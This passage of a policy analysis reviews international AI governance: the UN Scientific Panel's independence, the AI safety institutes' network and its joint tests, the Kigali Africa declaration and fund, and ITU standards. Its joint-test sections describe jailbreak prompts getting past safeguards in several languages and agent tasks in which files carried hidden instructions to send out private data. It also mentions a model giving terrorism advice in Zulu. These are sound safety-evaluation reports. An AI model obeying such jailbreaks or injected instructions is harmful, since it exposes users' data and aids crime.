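The panel also acknowledged that scientists do not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or how AI will change the labour market overall. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely include any measurement of their effects. It judged the summits much as the outside critics did, describing them, along with AI for Good and the World AI Conference, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

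The General Assembly asked for assessments that were relevant to policy but made no policy recommendations. The panel's members mostly kept to this, but they described a UN-based platform as a "promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. That is close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which set up the panel.

### Whether the panel is independent

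A week after publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown its independence from either industry or governments (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They start with funding and personal interests. The panel's report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of the members' interests. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

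They also question how the panel reached its conclusions. Its mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, yet the report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that members need not endorse every point. The report warns that developers do many safety assessments themselves, but it relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. It also devotes more space to catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. Without an account of how the panel chose its priorities, readers cannot tell whether those priorities reflect the evidence or the panel's membership.

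The researchers say they have found no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity. They want the panel to publish its method, records of its deliberations and its disagreements. They also call for public declarations of interests, a standing committee on conflicts, pooled funding, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy aims. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

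The UN had partly answered this criticism before it appeared. According to its FAQ, panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could cause a conflict, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. The preliminary report adds that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and that the drafting staff answer to the panel on content. Tucker and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the panel's documents do not address independence at all.

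Their narrower point still holds, because outsiders can't check a declaration that only UN officials can read, even though it may prevent a conflict. The complaint about disagreement is even stronger, because the panel could address it without new money or rules. Forty experts from different fields surely disagree about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and a government would learn more from their competing positions and reasons than from wording that all 40 could accept.

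### Whether two reports are one too many

Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, argues in its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* that the panel is redundant because it duplicates work by UNESCO and the ITU. The UN replies in its FAQ that no existing body fills the same gap, but that answer does not mention the International AI Safety Report, the closest match.

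| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | Over 30 writers led by Bengio | 40 members, co-chaired by Bengio and Ressa |
| Role of governments | Nominate experts who comment on a draft | Appoint the members |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
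| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Latest report | February 2026 | July 2026 (preliminary) |

The two overlap on capabilities, cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Besides Bengio, panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir also worked on the Safety Report, as senior advisers. The panel took the concept of the evidence dilemma from the Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly. When both reach the same conclusion, those are therefore not two independent findings.

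Bengio's team tried to limit the duplication. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition, partly to complement the panel's wider work. This divides the work reasonably between a detailed report on frontier risks and a broad report that reaches every UN member. Having two sponsors also makes the work harder to stop. The United States withheld its support from both reports, but both were still published. The main drawback is the time this takes from a small group of experts, above all Bengio.

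### From the Seoul statement to the Network

Joint testing began with a statement of intent on AI safety science that leaders adopted in Seoul in May 2024. Six months later, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a mission statement quoted by NIST, the American standards agency, they described it as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". China and India are not members.

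In December 2025, members meeting in San Diego renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the renaming as a shift in focus from institutional safety frameworks to the science of measurement.

The Network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) found no later joint test.

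### One joint test, step by step

In 2025, nine institutes, led by Singapore, tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they carried out the test.

The institutes first chose two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download. They assembled 699 English prompts from public datasets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

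Native speakers then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, or corrected machine translations. Singapore used Moonshot, its open-source testing toolkit, to run the prompts through both models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. The institutes' annotators also judged the answers in the languages they knew, and their judgment overrode the model's where the two differed.

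On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The organisers did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, with gaps of up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaks got past the safeguards most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. English did worst on privacy, where it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

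### Why the results differed

Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese test, using the same settings in slightly different computing environments, to see whether the environment affected the results. Apart from these repeats, Singapore ran the models, so the institutes' work differed mainly in how they translated the prompts and judged the answers.

Local law and culture affected those judgments. Canada's annotators assessed the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the request was harmless in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

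Canada also translated only part of the set and left out the jailbreaks, which can change a score considerably. A model that handles 60% of jailbreaks and 90% of other prompts acceptably would score 79% on the full set of 699 prompts, but 90% without the jailbreaks. Vij and colleagues warn that they may have left partly translated languages out of the headline figures.

Another source of error was the automated judge, which disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, a model had opened with a warning but then given harmful help, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the judge passed an answer that the human annotator failed. The model had mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained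 the sample requirements.

An error rate of 19% is larger than the gap between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but an institute that relied on the judge alone could not have told whether Japanese safeguards were really weaker. The human scores are better evidence, but they are also limited because most languages had few annotators and the results come from a single run.

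### Testing agents

The third exercise tested the actions of AI agents, whereas earlier ones had tested models' answers. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate strand on cyberattacks.

Singapore's strand had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked the agent for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained hidden instructions to send out private data. In a third group, the request itself was risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so a mistake could not hurt anyone.

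An agent passed a harmful task only by refusing it, and it failed a harmless task if it refused. An agent that refused everything would therefore have scored badly, so a developer could not make a useless product look safe.

Having learned from the previous exercise, the institutes used two automated judges instead of one, translated the judges' instructions, and recorded more about the quality of each answer. The judges still made mistakes and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues. The Network has no Indian member to check the Telugu and Hindi results.

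### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes in charge always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from annotating Kiswahili answers to writing ten new fraud tasks. The records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model, so national wealth cannot fully explain how the work was divided.

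After the exercise ends, an institute that has only translated and annotated may be unable to repeat the test when a new model comes out, or to test a danger that the lead institutes consider minor. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one strand.

The existing arrangement has advantages, since a single platform is cheaper and makes results easier to compare. The records also cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a different role. But if one purpose of the Network is to help more governments assess AI for themselves, it should eventually produce more institutes that can run a test from start to finish.

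### What the Network has agreed

Since the renaming, the members' main published work has been guidance on how to test. In February 2026, they listed eight points of agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- set a clear objective before they begin
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
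- check the quality of their results
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and design tests that reflect real conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

Much of this is ordinary good scientific practice, but the members' own tests had not always followed it. A single run, for example, gives little idea of how much a score would vary between runs.

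They left five questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritise with limited resources, which information to withhold, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

By their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the members had completed their first best-practice document, written for independent evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes also published answers to open questions. France advised evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform, start with light tests, and test more thoroughly only where those find something. Canada argued for being open about methods but keeping dangerous datasets and jailbreak techniques secret. Singapore explained how to build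 realistic tests of complete systems. The members plan further guidance on agents.

### What the Network cannot do

The Network cannot block a release or compel a company to hand over a model. Developers decide who may examine their models and how closely. The multilingual test avoided this problem because anyone could download both models, but the most capable models are usually closed. Auditors hired under the White House accord could use the Network's guidance, but the Network cannot require it.

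A national government can go much further. In June 2026, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. They criticise the suspension because it relied on executive discretion without a statutory process. Shared testing methods could give such decisions a firmer basis, but only if the government chose to use them.

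### Two projects from New Delhi

The New Delhi summit produced plans for two more joint research projects. The International Network of AI for Science Institutions would connect research bodies that use AI in their work. The AI Safety Commons, which one of the summit's working groups proposed, would be a repository of testing tools. It is not clear that either has members, funding or output of its own.

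The Commons would have plenty of material to collect. Singapore has already put the datasets and metrics from the multilingual test on Moonshot for public use, and the Network's guidance is also public. The project needs an institution willing to pay for the work and keep the tools up to date, as Singapore did for the joint tests. The science network also needs a host, and participating institutions would have to agree on what to share, such as data, computing time or staff.

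## The Kigali summit, the Africa Declaration and the $60 billion fund

The Global AI Summit on Africa met in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025, seven weeks after the Paris signatories named it as a place to follow up on their commitments. Rwanda's ICT ministry organised it with the World Economic Forum and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), a technology policy centre in Kigali. The theme was how AI could create work for Africa's fast-growing labour force.

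C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) counts more than 2,000 delegates of over 97 nationalities. They came by invitation, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI Summit on Africa* (2025). The programme listed the presidents of Rwanda and Togo, the chair of the African Union Commission and the head of the ITU, as well as remarks by Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

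The summit ended with the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, which AI Expo Africa published in full (2025). The preamble refers once to the "foundational outcomes" of Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, but the signatories did not name those outcomes or report what anyone had done about them. They drew more on African texts, such as the African Union's AI strategy and data policy framework. Although Kigali was nominally a follow-up to Paris, nobody seems to have used it to check the Paris commitments.

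### Seven areas of commitment

The declaration has seven groups of promises.

| Area | Main promises | Number | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | AI education at all levels, stronger PhD programmes, public AI literacy, an African AI Scientific Panel | None | None |
| Data | A framework for open datasets and models; common standards for security and privacy | None | None |
| Computing infrastructure | Regional data centres on a continental network; affordable access for universities and start-ups | None | None |
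| Markets | Regional hubs for new companies; "Africa-first" procurement; schemes for testing products and rules | None | None |
| Investment | An Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | None |
| Governance | National policies in line with the African Union's strategy; a platform for sharing knowledge | None | None |
| Institutional cooperation | An Africa AI Council | None | Smart Africa Steering Committee |

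None of the seven areas has a deadline. The fund's size is the only numerical target, and the Smart Africa Steering Committee is the only body given a specific task. Smart Africa is an alliance of about 40 African countries, along with companies and other partners. It grew out of a 2013 summit in Kigali, and the African Union Commission and the ITU co-chair its steering committee.

The Africa Declaration is nevertheless worded more firmly than the summit declarations. It uses "we shall" ten times and closes with a formula that diplomats normally use for treaties. But it has no clause on ratification, entry into force or disputes, and it is called a declaration, so it is probably a political promise rather than a legally binding one.

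The declaration's promise on computing is firmly worded but vague. The signatories said they would ensure that universities and start-ups had access to affordable high-performance computing, but they gave no price, capacity or year. A government could therefore claim progress after subsidising a single server. A promise of a certain number of computing hours by 2028 would have been easy to check. CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* praised the declaration's ambition but called it "very, very fluffy in parts".

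The choice of subjects makes sense given how little computing power is available in Africa. The continent has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists have the computing power they need for complex work, according to *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* by CIPESA, a Ugandan organisation that works on internet policy and rights.

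### Very little on the risks of advanced AI

The declaration uses the word "safe" once, to describe the economy that the fund is supposed to create, and never uses "safety" or "frontier". It mentions risks three times, always in general terms, and calls for safeguards to prevent harm without specifying the harm. It comes closest to the subject of the Bletchley summit when it endorses an African AI Scientific Panel to study the risks, opportunities and effects of AI on the continent. There is no public record of anyone appointing the panel's members.

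A month later, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) argued that African governments could not leave this subject to others, because the harm from advanced AI would probably be disproportionately severe in Africa. Language models make more false claims in African languages than in English, and their safeguards are easier to get around. In one documented case, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. The joint test led by Singapore found a similar weakness in Kiswahili, which supports this part of the paper's argument.

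The paper proposed that the new Africa AI Council set up a temporary working group on safety and security, followed by a permanent regional task force that could test models in local conditions. None of the Council's six current working groups is devoted to safety, although the governance group could take it up. The paper also refers to Africa's "exclusion" from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. That word is too strong, since Kenya was a founding member, but no other African country belongs to the network.

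### Who signed, and for whom

Reports disagree on how many parties signed the declaration. Werner (2025) wrote in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund* that all 55 African Union members had endorsed it. TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa's AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025) gives 54 signatories "including the African Union", and the South African law firm Deneys gives 52 countries in *A is for Africa*.

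The last two figures are both right, because the published list has 54 entries: 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa. The list omits three of the African Union members given in Digital Policy Alert's *Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026): the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara. Some sources count 49 countries, perhaps from an earlier version of the list.

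A country's absence from the list is not necessarily a protest. Tanzania is absent, for example, but C4IR Rwanda's page names its education minister among the speakers. The Democratic Republic of Congo had a more obvious reason to stay away, because it was in conflict with Rwanda, but no public explanation from its government has surfaced.

The signatories described themselves as "ministers and officials, duly authorized to that effect", so news reports that "African leaders" signed could mislead readers into thinking that presidents did. The list of signatories names countries but not individuals, so it does not show which governments sent a minister and which sent a civil servant. This matters most for the fund, because an ICT minister can rarely commit a national budget without the finance ministry.

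### What happened to the $60 billion

The declaration has one sentence on financing the fund, which "will be established, leveraging public, private, and philanthropic capital". No government, company or foundation promised a share. The organisers described the fund more cautiously. Crystal Rugege, who heads C4IR and presented the declaration, referred to "ambitions to raise" the money, according to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. The World Economic Forum, the co-organiser, called the fund "proposed" in *What role will private equity play in Africa's AI future?* (2025), published on its website.

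The $60 billion is therefore a fundraising target, although many headlines called it a pledge. Unlike the Green Climate Fund, it has no donors who have publicly announced an amount, signed an agreement or paid.

| What one would want to know | Public record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Target | $60 billion |
| Named contributors | None found |
| Signed contributions | None found |
| Money paid in | None found |
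| Manager | None found |
| Projects financed | None found |

A month after the summit, a Senegalese official told reporters that nothing concrete would happen before the next African Union summit because it was unclear how the fund would be governed. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful and pointed out that the fund had at least been costed. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reports both remarks and found in January 2026 that the fund was still "largely on paper", with no funding formula or timetable. The article has some mistakes, such as listing the Democratic Republic of Congo as a signatory, but nothing published since contradicts its main finding. The declaration does not break down the $60 billion, so outsiders cannot check the costing.

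The target was also very large for its market. According to News Ghana, African start-ups raised a little over $200 million for AI in two years, so the fund would be about 300 times as large. The comparison is not exact, since much of the money was meant for data centres, education and research. Public money on this scale would be hard to find, because African public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024 and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Private investors would have to provide most of the capital, and they would first want to know who managed the fund and how it would earn a return.

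### Projects that the fund did not pay for

Several projects announced in Kigali at the same time were separate from the fund. The Gates Foundation agreed with Rwanda's ICT ministry to invest $7.5 million in an AI Scaling Hub, which would start with healthcare, agriculture and education. That investment equals one eight-thousandth of the $60 billion. The foundation planned similar centres in Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal within a year.

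Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced an "AI Factory", a data centre with Nvidia chips. CIPESA reported that the first site would open in South Africa in June 2025, followed by sites in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. These would help with the shortage of computing power that the signatories had described. However, Cassava is a private company that will sell the service, and there is no sign that the Africa AI Fund contributed to the project.

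The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme started a different initiative at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. They want to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 and help create up to 40 million jobs, according to Developing Telecoms' *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035* (2026). This is also a target, but it has two named sponsors and an end date. By October the sponsors were moving to implement it, beginning with five countries, according to Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026).

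In November 2026, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a third plan, totalling $50 billion, with a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund at its core, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). There would have been less reason to propose it if the Kigali fund had already been investing.

### The Africa AI Council

The Council has made more progress, though slowly. According to Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025), Smart Africa launched the idea at a meeting in Rabat before the Paris summit and planned to present the Council's 15 members in Kigali in April. But the steering committee and the signatories in Kigali only endorsed its creation. The Kigali summit gave the Council wider political backing, but Smart Africa would probably have created it anyway.

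Smart Africa's board announced the Council's members in November 2025, seven months late. More than 400 people of 57 nationalities had applied, according to the press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025). Seven members are the ICT ministers of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who both represent researchers, and Karim Beguir, who runs the AI company InstaDeep. Google, Microsoft, the telecoms company Orange and the Gates Foundation each have a senior employee on the Council.

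Half of the independent members therefore work for large organisations headquartered outside Africa. They bring money and technical knowledge that the Council would otherwise struggle to obtain. But Google and Microsoft also sell AI services to African governments, and the Council will advise those governments on procurement, data and regulation. The press release mentions no rules on conflicts of interest.

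Rwanda also has an unusually strong position. President Paul Kagame chairs the Smart Africa board that established the Council, his ICT minister sits on the Council, and he now also co-chairs the AI for Good Global Commission, as allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026) reported. Having one government this committed makes it easier to keep the process going, but Rwanda's roles also make it harder for its opponents to see the Council as neutral.

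The Council can only make recommendations. It held its first in-person meeting in March 2026, during a mobile industry trade fair in Barcelona. A Smart Africa director reported progress afterwards on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) mentions no specific decision. To support the Council, Qhala, a Kenyan technology firm that helped draft the declaration, has been preparing a governance toolkit, an index of AI talent and a framework for an African research centre, according to ITWeb's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. It is not clear whether the Council has adopted any of them.

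On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to help the Council's six working groups, which cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. Officials, researchers and executives will work in short "sprints", each on one question from a working group. This could be more useful than another general statement, because outsiders can check whether a specific question was answered. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), the announcement gave no dates for the first sprints and did not explain how participants would be chosen. Twenty months after the Kigali summit, there is still no public record of a government carrying out a recommendation from the Council.

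### Conflict, follow-through and participation

The best-known criticism of the summit came from a participant, Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at Brookings. In *AI is not Africa's savior*, Okolo (2025) welcomed the declaration as the first cohesive agreement on AI within the continent. But she warned that there had been little transparency about how governments would implement earlier AI declarations or what had become of the money promised in them. She thought the success of this declaration would depend on whether its signatories followed through. The fund's empty record suggests her concern was justified.

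Okolo also noticed that prominent funders were missing, particularly European and North American development agencies, and that few African Union staff had come. She attributed this to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo. Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on her own observation, and agencies could have stayed away for other reasons, such as budget cuts. If she is right, holding the summit in Rwanda kept some of the fund's most likely contributors away from its announcement. She also worried about other divisions, including the war in Sudan and the departure of several governments from the West African bloc ECOWAS. She thought such fragmentation could widen the gap in AI between larger and smaller countries.

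Okolo's third complaint was that many speakers treated AI as a cure for problems of government, poverty and infrastructure. Attendees at a session sponsored by Google and two other organisations were given a report that called AI "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. Okolo pointed out that companies have a commercial interest in such claims, since African governments may be their largest customers on the continent.

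Civil society groups were more concerned about who had taken part. CIPESA, Mozilla, Pollicy and several other organisations wrote to African leaders and the summit's organisers, asking for decent AI jobs, meaningful public participation in governance, and resources for inclusive AI development. They praised the summit's discussions but wanted critical voices to take part in the decisions too. Their call had 25 signatories when it was published in CIPESA's *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans*.

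The open call for nominations to the Council went some way towards this, but the result did not go very far, as the 15 members included seven ministers and at least five company executives. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* describes a separate Africa Public Interest AI Council, formed since then to advise governments on public participation, local languages and data ownership. Its founders evidently thought the existing bodies had left a gap.

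### Whether Africa now has a common position

The organisers could fairly reply that critics are judging the summit by the wrong standard. They presented it as a chance for Africa to work out its own approach after Paris (African Business, *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*, 2025). Kagame told delegates that Africa must be "an active player" and not just a market (Ochieng, *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, 2025). Lacina Koné, the head of Smart Africa, warned that African countries would become more dependent on American and Chinese technology if they did not invest.

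Small markets have good reasons to coordinate. A company that must satisfy 52 sets of data rules may serve only the largest countries, and a single government has little power to bargain with a frontier developer. By this argument, getting 52 countries to agree on priorities was an achievement even before anyone funded those priorities. Only three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

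But much of the common position predated the summit. The African Union had adopted its continental AI strategy in July 2024, and its Commission endorsed the Paris statement in its own name. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* welcomed the Kigali text partly because it combined parts of existing strategies. Combining them is useful, but it makes the declaration's own influence hard to isolate.

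African governments have continued to produce joint texts on AI. An African Union dialogue in May 2025 declared AI a strategic priority for the continent, according to the union. In April 2026 the union's Peace and Security Council adopted a statement on AI, peace and security (*Communiqué*, 2026).

The closest thing to a test was the preparation for the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) held a regional consultation to shape what it called Africa's "collective voice", and participants produced an Addis Ababa Declaration on AI governance. This is evidence that African delegations prepared together for an international negotiation, but weaker evidence that Kigali played a part. UNECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* traces the consultation to the Global Digital Compact and the General Assembly's resolution, and mentions neither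 the Kigali declaration nor the Africa AI Council.

African governments have also made some important choices separately. Togo and Sudan, which both signed the Kigali declaration, joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, when few other African countries had. The declaration did not rule this out, because its signatories had not agreed on how to deal with rival American and Chinese initiatives.

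Rugege ended the Kigali summit by asking delegates to return with progress to report, including infrastructure built and companies that had grown. Okolo wrote in August 2025 that the organisers were preparing a second meeting. That meeting does not seem to have been held by early December 2026, and no progress report has been published instead.

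## AI for Good and the United Nations dialogue

Three months after the Kigali meeting, governments had another opportunity to follow up on the Paris commitments at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. A year later, the United Nations opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same city. The two events shared a conference centre and overlapped by a day in July 2026. AI for Good is a large annual event with exhibitions and technical meetings, whereas the Dialogue is a political forum that the General Assembly set up for all 193 UN members.

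### The ITU and its summit

European states founded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1865 to make their telegraph networks work across borders, and it became a UN agency after the Second World War. Its 194 member states use it to allocate radio frequencies and satellite orbits and to agree on technical standards. Companies and universities can also join, and their engineers write much of the standards. The ITU has no authority over AI developers.

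The ITU launched AI for Good in 2017, and the 2026 edition set a record for visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). About 50 other UN bodies take part. Companies exhibit robots and other products, instructors run training workshops, and engineers discuss standards. In 2024 the ITU added a governance day for ministers, regulators and other officials.

### The governance day in 2025

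The second governance day took place on 10 July 2025, five months after the Paris summit. Its co-chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, who runs the telecommunications regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, who had headed the Paris summit. An ITU official told the opening session that 76% of attendees came from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025).

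In the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) summarised the day in ten points. They called for practical measures instead of high-level declarations, a seat at the table for every country, and more openness about how developers build and test AI systems. They also wanted help for countries that lack skills and money, limits on AI's use of energy and water, and better technical standards and audits. They argued that governing computing power and large models becomes more important as the models grow more capable.

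The co-chairs used the word "should" nine times, but they set no dates and named no government or company that should act. Their points on inclusion, skills and energy match priorities in the Paris statement, so the day loosely continued that discussion. However, they did not mention the Paris summit or review what anyone had done since February, though delegates may have discussed that progress in the room. Bouverot knew the Paris commitments better than almost anyone and could easily have added a paragraph on their progress, although the signatories had not asked for one.

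The ITU later suggested the ten points as an input to the UN's Global Dialogue in 2026, although no one had yet reported on what came of the previous list of principles.

### The 2026 edition and the new Commission

The programme of 7–10 July 2026 covered the security of AI agents, testing, deepfakes, quantum computing and data centres' energy use. Its most prominent addition was the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. Those listed by Tanner and colleagues include heads of state or government from Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. The Commission also includes the heads of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff and the ITU's secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched the Commission on 2 July.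 At its first meeting, on 8 July, it made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

The Commission cannot make rules. Its members are supposed to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that neither the American nor the Chinese government belongs to it, although companies from both countries do. It also has no members from civil society or universities. An open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear when AI harms them.

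The Commission takes no binding decisions, so nobody loses a vote by being left out, but its main benefit to members is regular contact with heads of government. Companies that want to sell AI to those governments now have access that their critics lack. The ITU could easily fix this by appointing a few of those critics.

### What the Broadband Commission achieved

The ITU modelled the new body on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. Stokel-Walker thinks the earlier commission shows the limits of voluntary initiatives, because a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of advocacy.

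About 30% of people were online in 2010. In 2018 the Broadband Commission set a target of 75% by 2025, and the world has come within about two percentage points of it, with 2.2 billion people still offline. Phone companies built the networks and smartphones became much cheaper, so most of the increase would probably have happened without the commission.

The Broadband Commission published numerical targets that anyone could compare with the ITU's statistics, but Tanner and colleagues report a priority for the new Commission and no target. Progress on AI is also harder to measure than the number of internet connections. Someone with a cheap phone and a chatbot that works badly in their language has access to AI in some sense, and the Commission would have to decide whether to count that as access.

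### From a study group to a working test

The ITU's standards may matter more than its Commission, though they get much less attention. A standard begins as a proposal from a member government or company to a study group, a committee of specialists in one technical area. An editor collects comments and redrafts the text over several meetings. Once the study group agrees, the ITU usually gives all members four weeks to object. If nobody raises a serious objection, the text becomes a "Recommendation", which the ITU publishes for free.

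ITU members adopted Recommendation F.748.44 in March 2025. Its supporters call it the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks. A benchmark compares models using a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules. The next step was to turn the standard into a system that can run the tests. Its backers describe this system as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI.

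A workshop at AI for Good on 8 July 2026 built on the benchmarking work of Study Group 21, the ITU's multimedia group. At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, launched an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. The ITU also started two focus groups, which explore a subject before formal standards work begins. One covers AI in robots and other physical machines, and the other covers ways to verify the identity of AI agents.

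Sixteen months passed between the adoption of the standard and the workshop, which is quick for an international body but slow for AI. The UN's Scientific Panel cites a doubling every four to seven months in the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete. At that rate, the length would have grown between 5 and 16 times over those sixteen months. A standard that fixes how to choose questions, run the test and report the results would last longer than one that fixes the questions themselves, which would soon be too easy.

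### Why anyone follows a standard

ITU Recommendations are voluntary, but companies follow many of them closely. The clearest reason is that their products would not work otherwise. The ITU helped write the H.264 standard for compressing video, and a phone that did not support it could not play much of the video on the internet.

A benchmark lacks this advantage, because a model works just as well if its developer never runs the test. Philippe Metzger, who heads another standards organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission, told Stokel-Walker that a recognised standard gives a company credibility and access to markets, and makes it "more bankable". These commercial reasons to comply become strong only when a customer, lender or government asks for the test result.

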